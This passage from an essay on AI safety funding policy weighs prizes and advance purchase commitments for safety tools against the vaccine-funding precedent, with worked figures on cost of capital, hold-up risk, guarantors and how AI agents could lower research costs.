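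The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could bring tool makers more customers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, according to the Associated Press. But the accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. A tool maker deciding whether to spend $5 million has good reason to give it much less weight than the Illinois law, because a company could drop its auditor when an audit became inconvenient.

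### Where medicine is a poor guide

AI research moves quickly enough to remove one of the main objections to prizes, the long wait for payment. If capital costs 11% a year, a ten-year wait nearly triples what a drug developer has to earn back, but a software team that waits 18 months needs only 17% more than it spent. However, the same speed shortens a tool's useful life, so a ten-year purchase contract would make little sense for a tool that might fail on next year's models.

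Investors in AI may demand far more than 11%, which would raise the price again. Delaney argues that high returns favor prizes, because the funder can keep its money invested until somebody wins, and he thinks this could more than double its value. A reader replied that researchers can invest too. If everyone earns 50% a year, $10 million today becomes $22.5 million in two years, but a team that could have earned the same return would value a $22.5 million prize two years away at only $10 million today. The funder gains only if its investments do better than the team's alternatives, which may be true if the competitor is an academic, but probably not if the competitor gave up shares in an AI company to take part.

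Investing for high returns also makes the promised payment less secure. A fund that keeps its $42 million in AI shares could lose half of it just as a team finished its work. The World Bank's guarantee removed that kind of risk from the pneumococcal fund, and an AI commitment would need safe assets or a similarly strong guarantor.

Gavi bought vaccines for dozens of countries that did not want to keep them from one another. The customers for an AI safety tool are a few companies that compete fiercely, and one of them could buy the tool's maker and refuse to sell the tool to the others. The contract should therefore require any later owner to sell to every company on the same terms. Having so few customers also makes the hold-up problem severe, because they can push the price down once the maker has paid for the research. A price fixed in advance is therefore at least as useful here as it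 was for vaccines.

AI safety has no regulator like the FDA to check results, so funders have to create and pay for their own judges, who need enough standing that a losing company accepts their decision. This makes each new pull incentive slower to set up, which is a reason to use the same judge for several of them.

Automated research could change the costs most. A reader of the proposal for the OpenAI Foundation pointed out that AI systems may already be able to solve safety problems that have a clear score. The writer replied that these systems do best where each small improvement shows up in the score, and worst where the goal is clear but nobody knows how to reach it. If the writer is right, prizes are still useful where nobody knows how to reach the goal. But if AI agents cut the cost of an attempt at the detection tool from $5 million to $500,000, a $4.2 million fund would attract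 the same four teams, and the $42 million fund would pay ten times as much as needed.

A funder can avoid overpaying by starting low. It could offer $4 million and add $2 million a month until a tool passes. A team that waits for more money would risk losing to another team. If AI agents can do the whole task, the funder could instead skip the contest and pay for the computing directly. Grants would still have to pay people to decide which behaviours to look for and whether the sealed models resemble real dangers, because no contract can specify those answers in advance.
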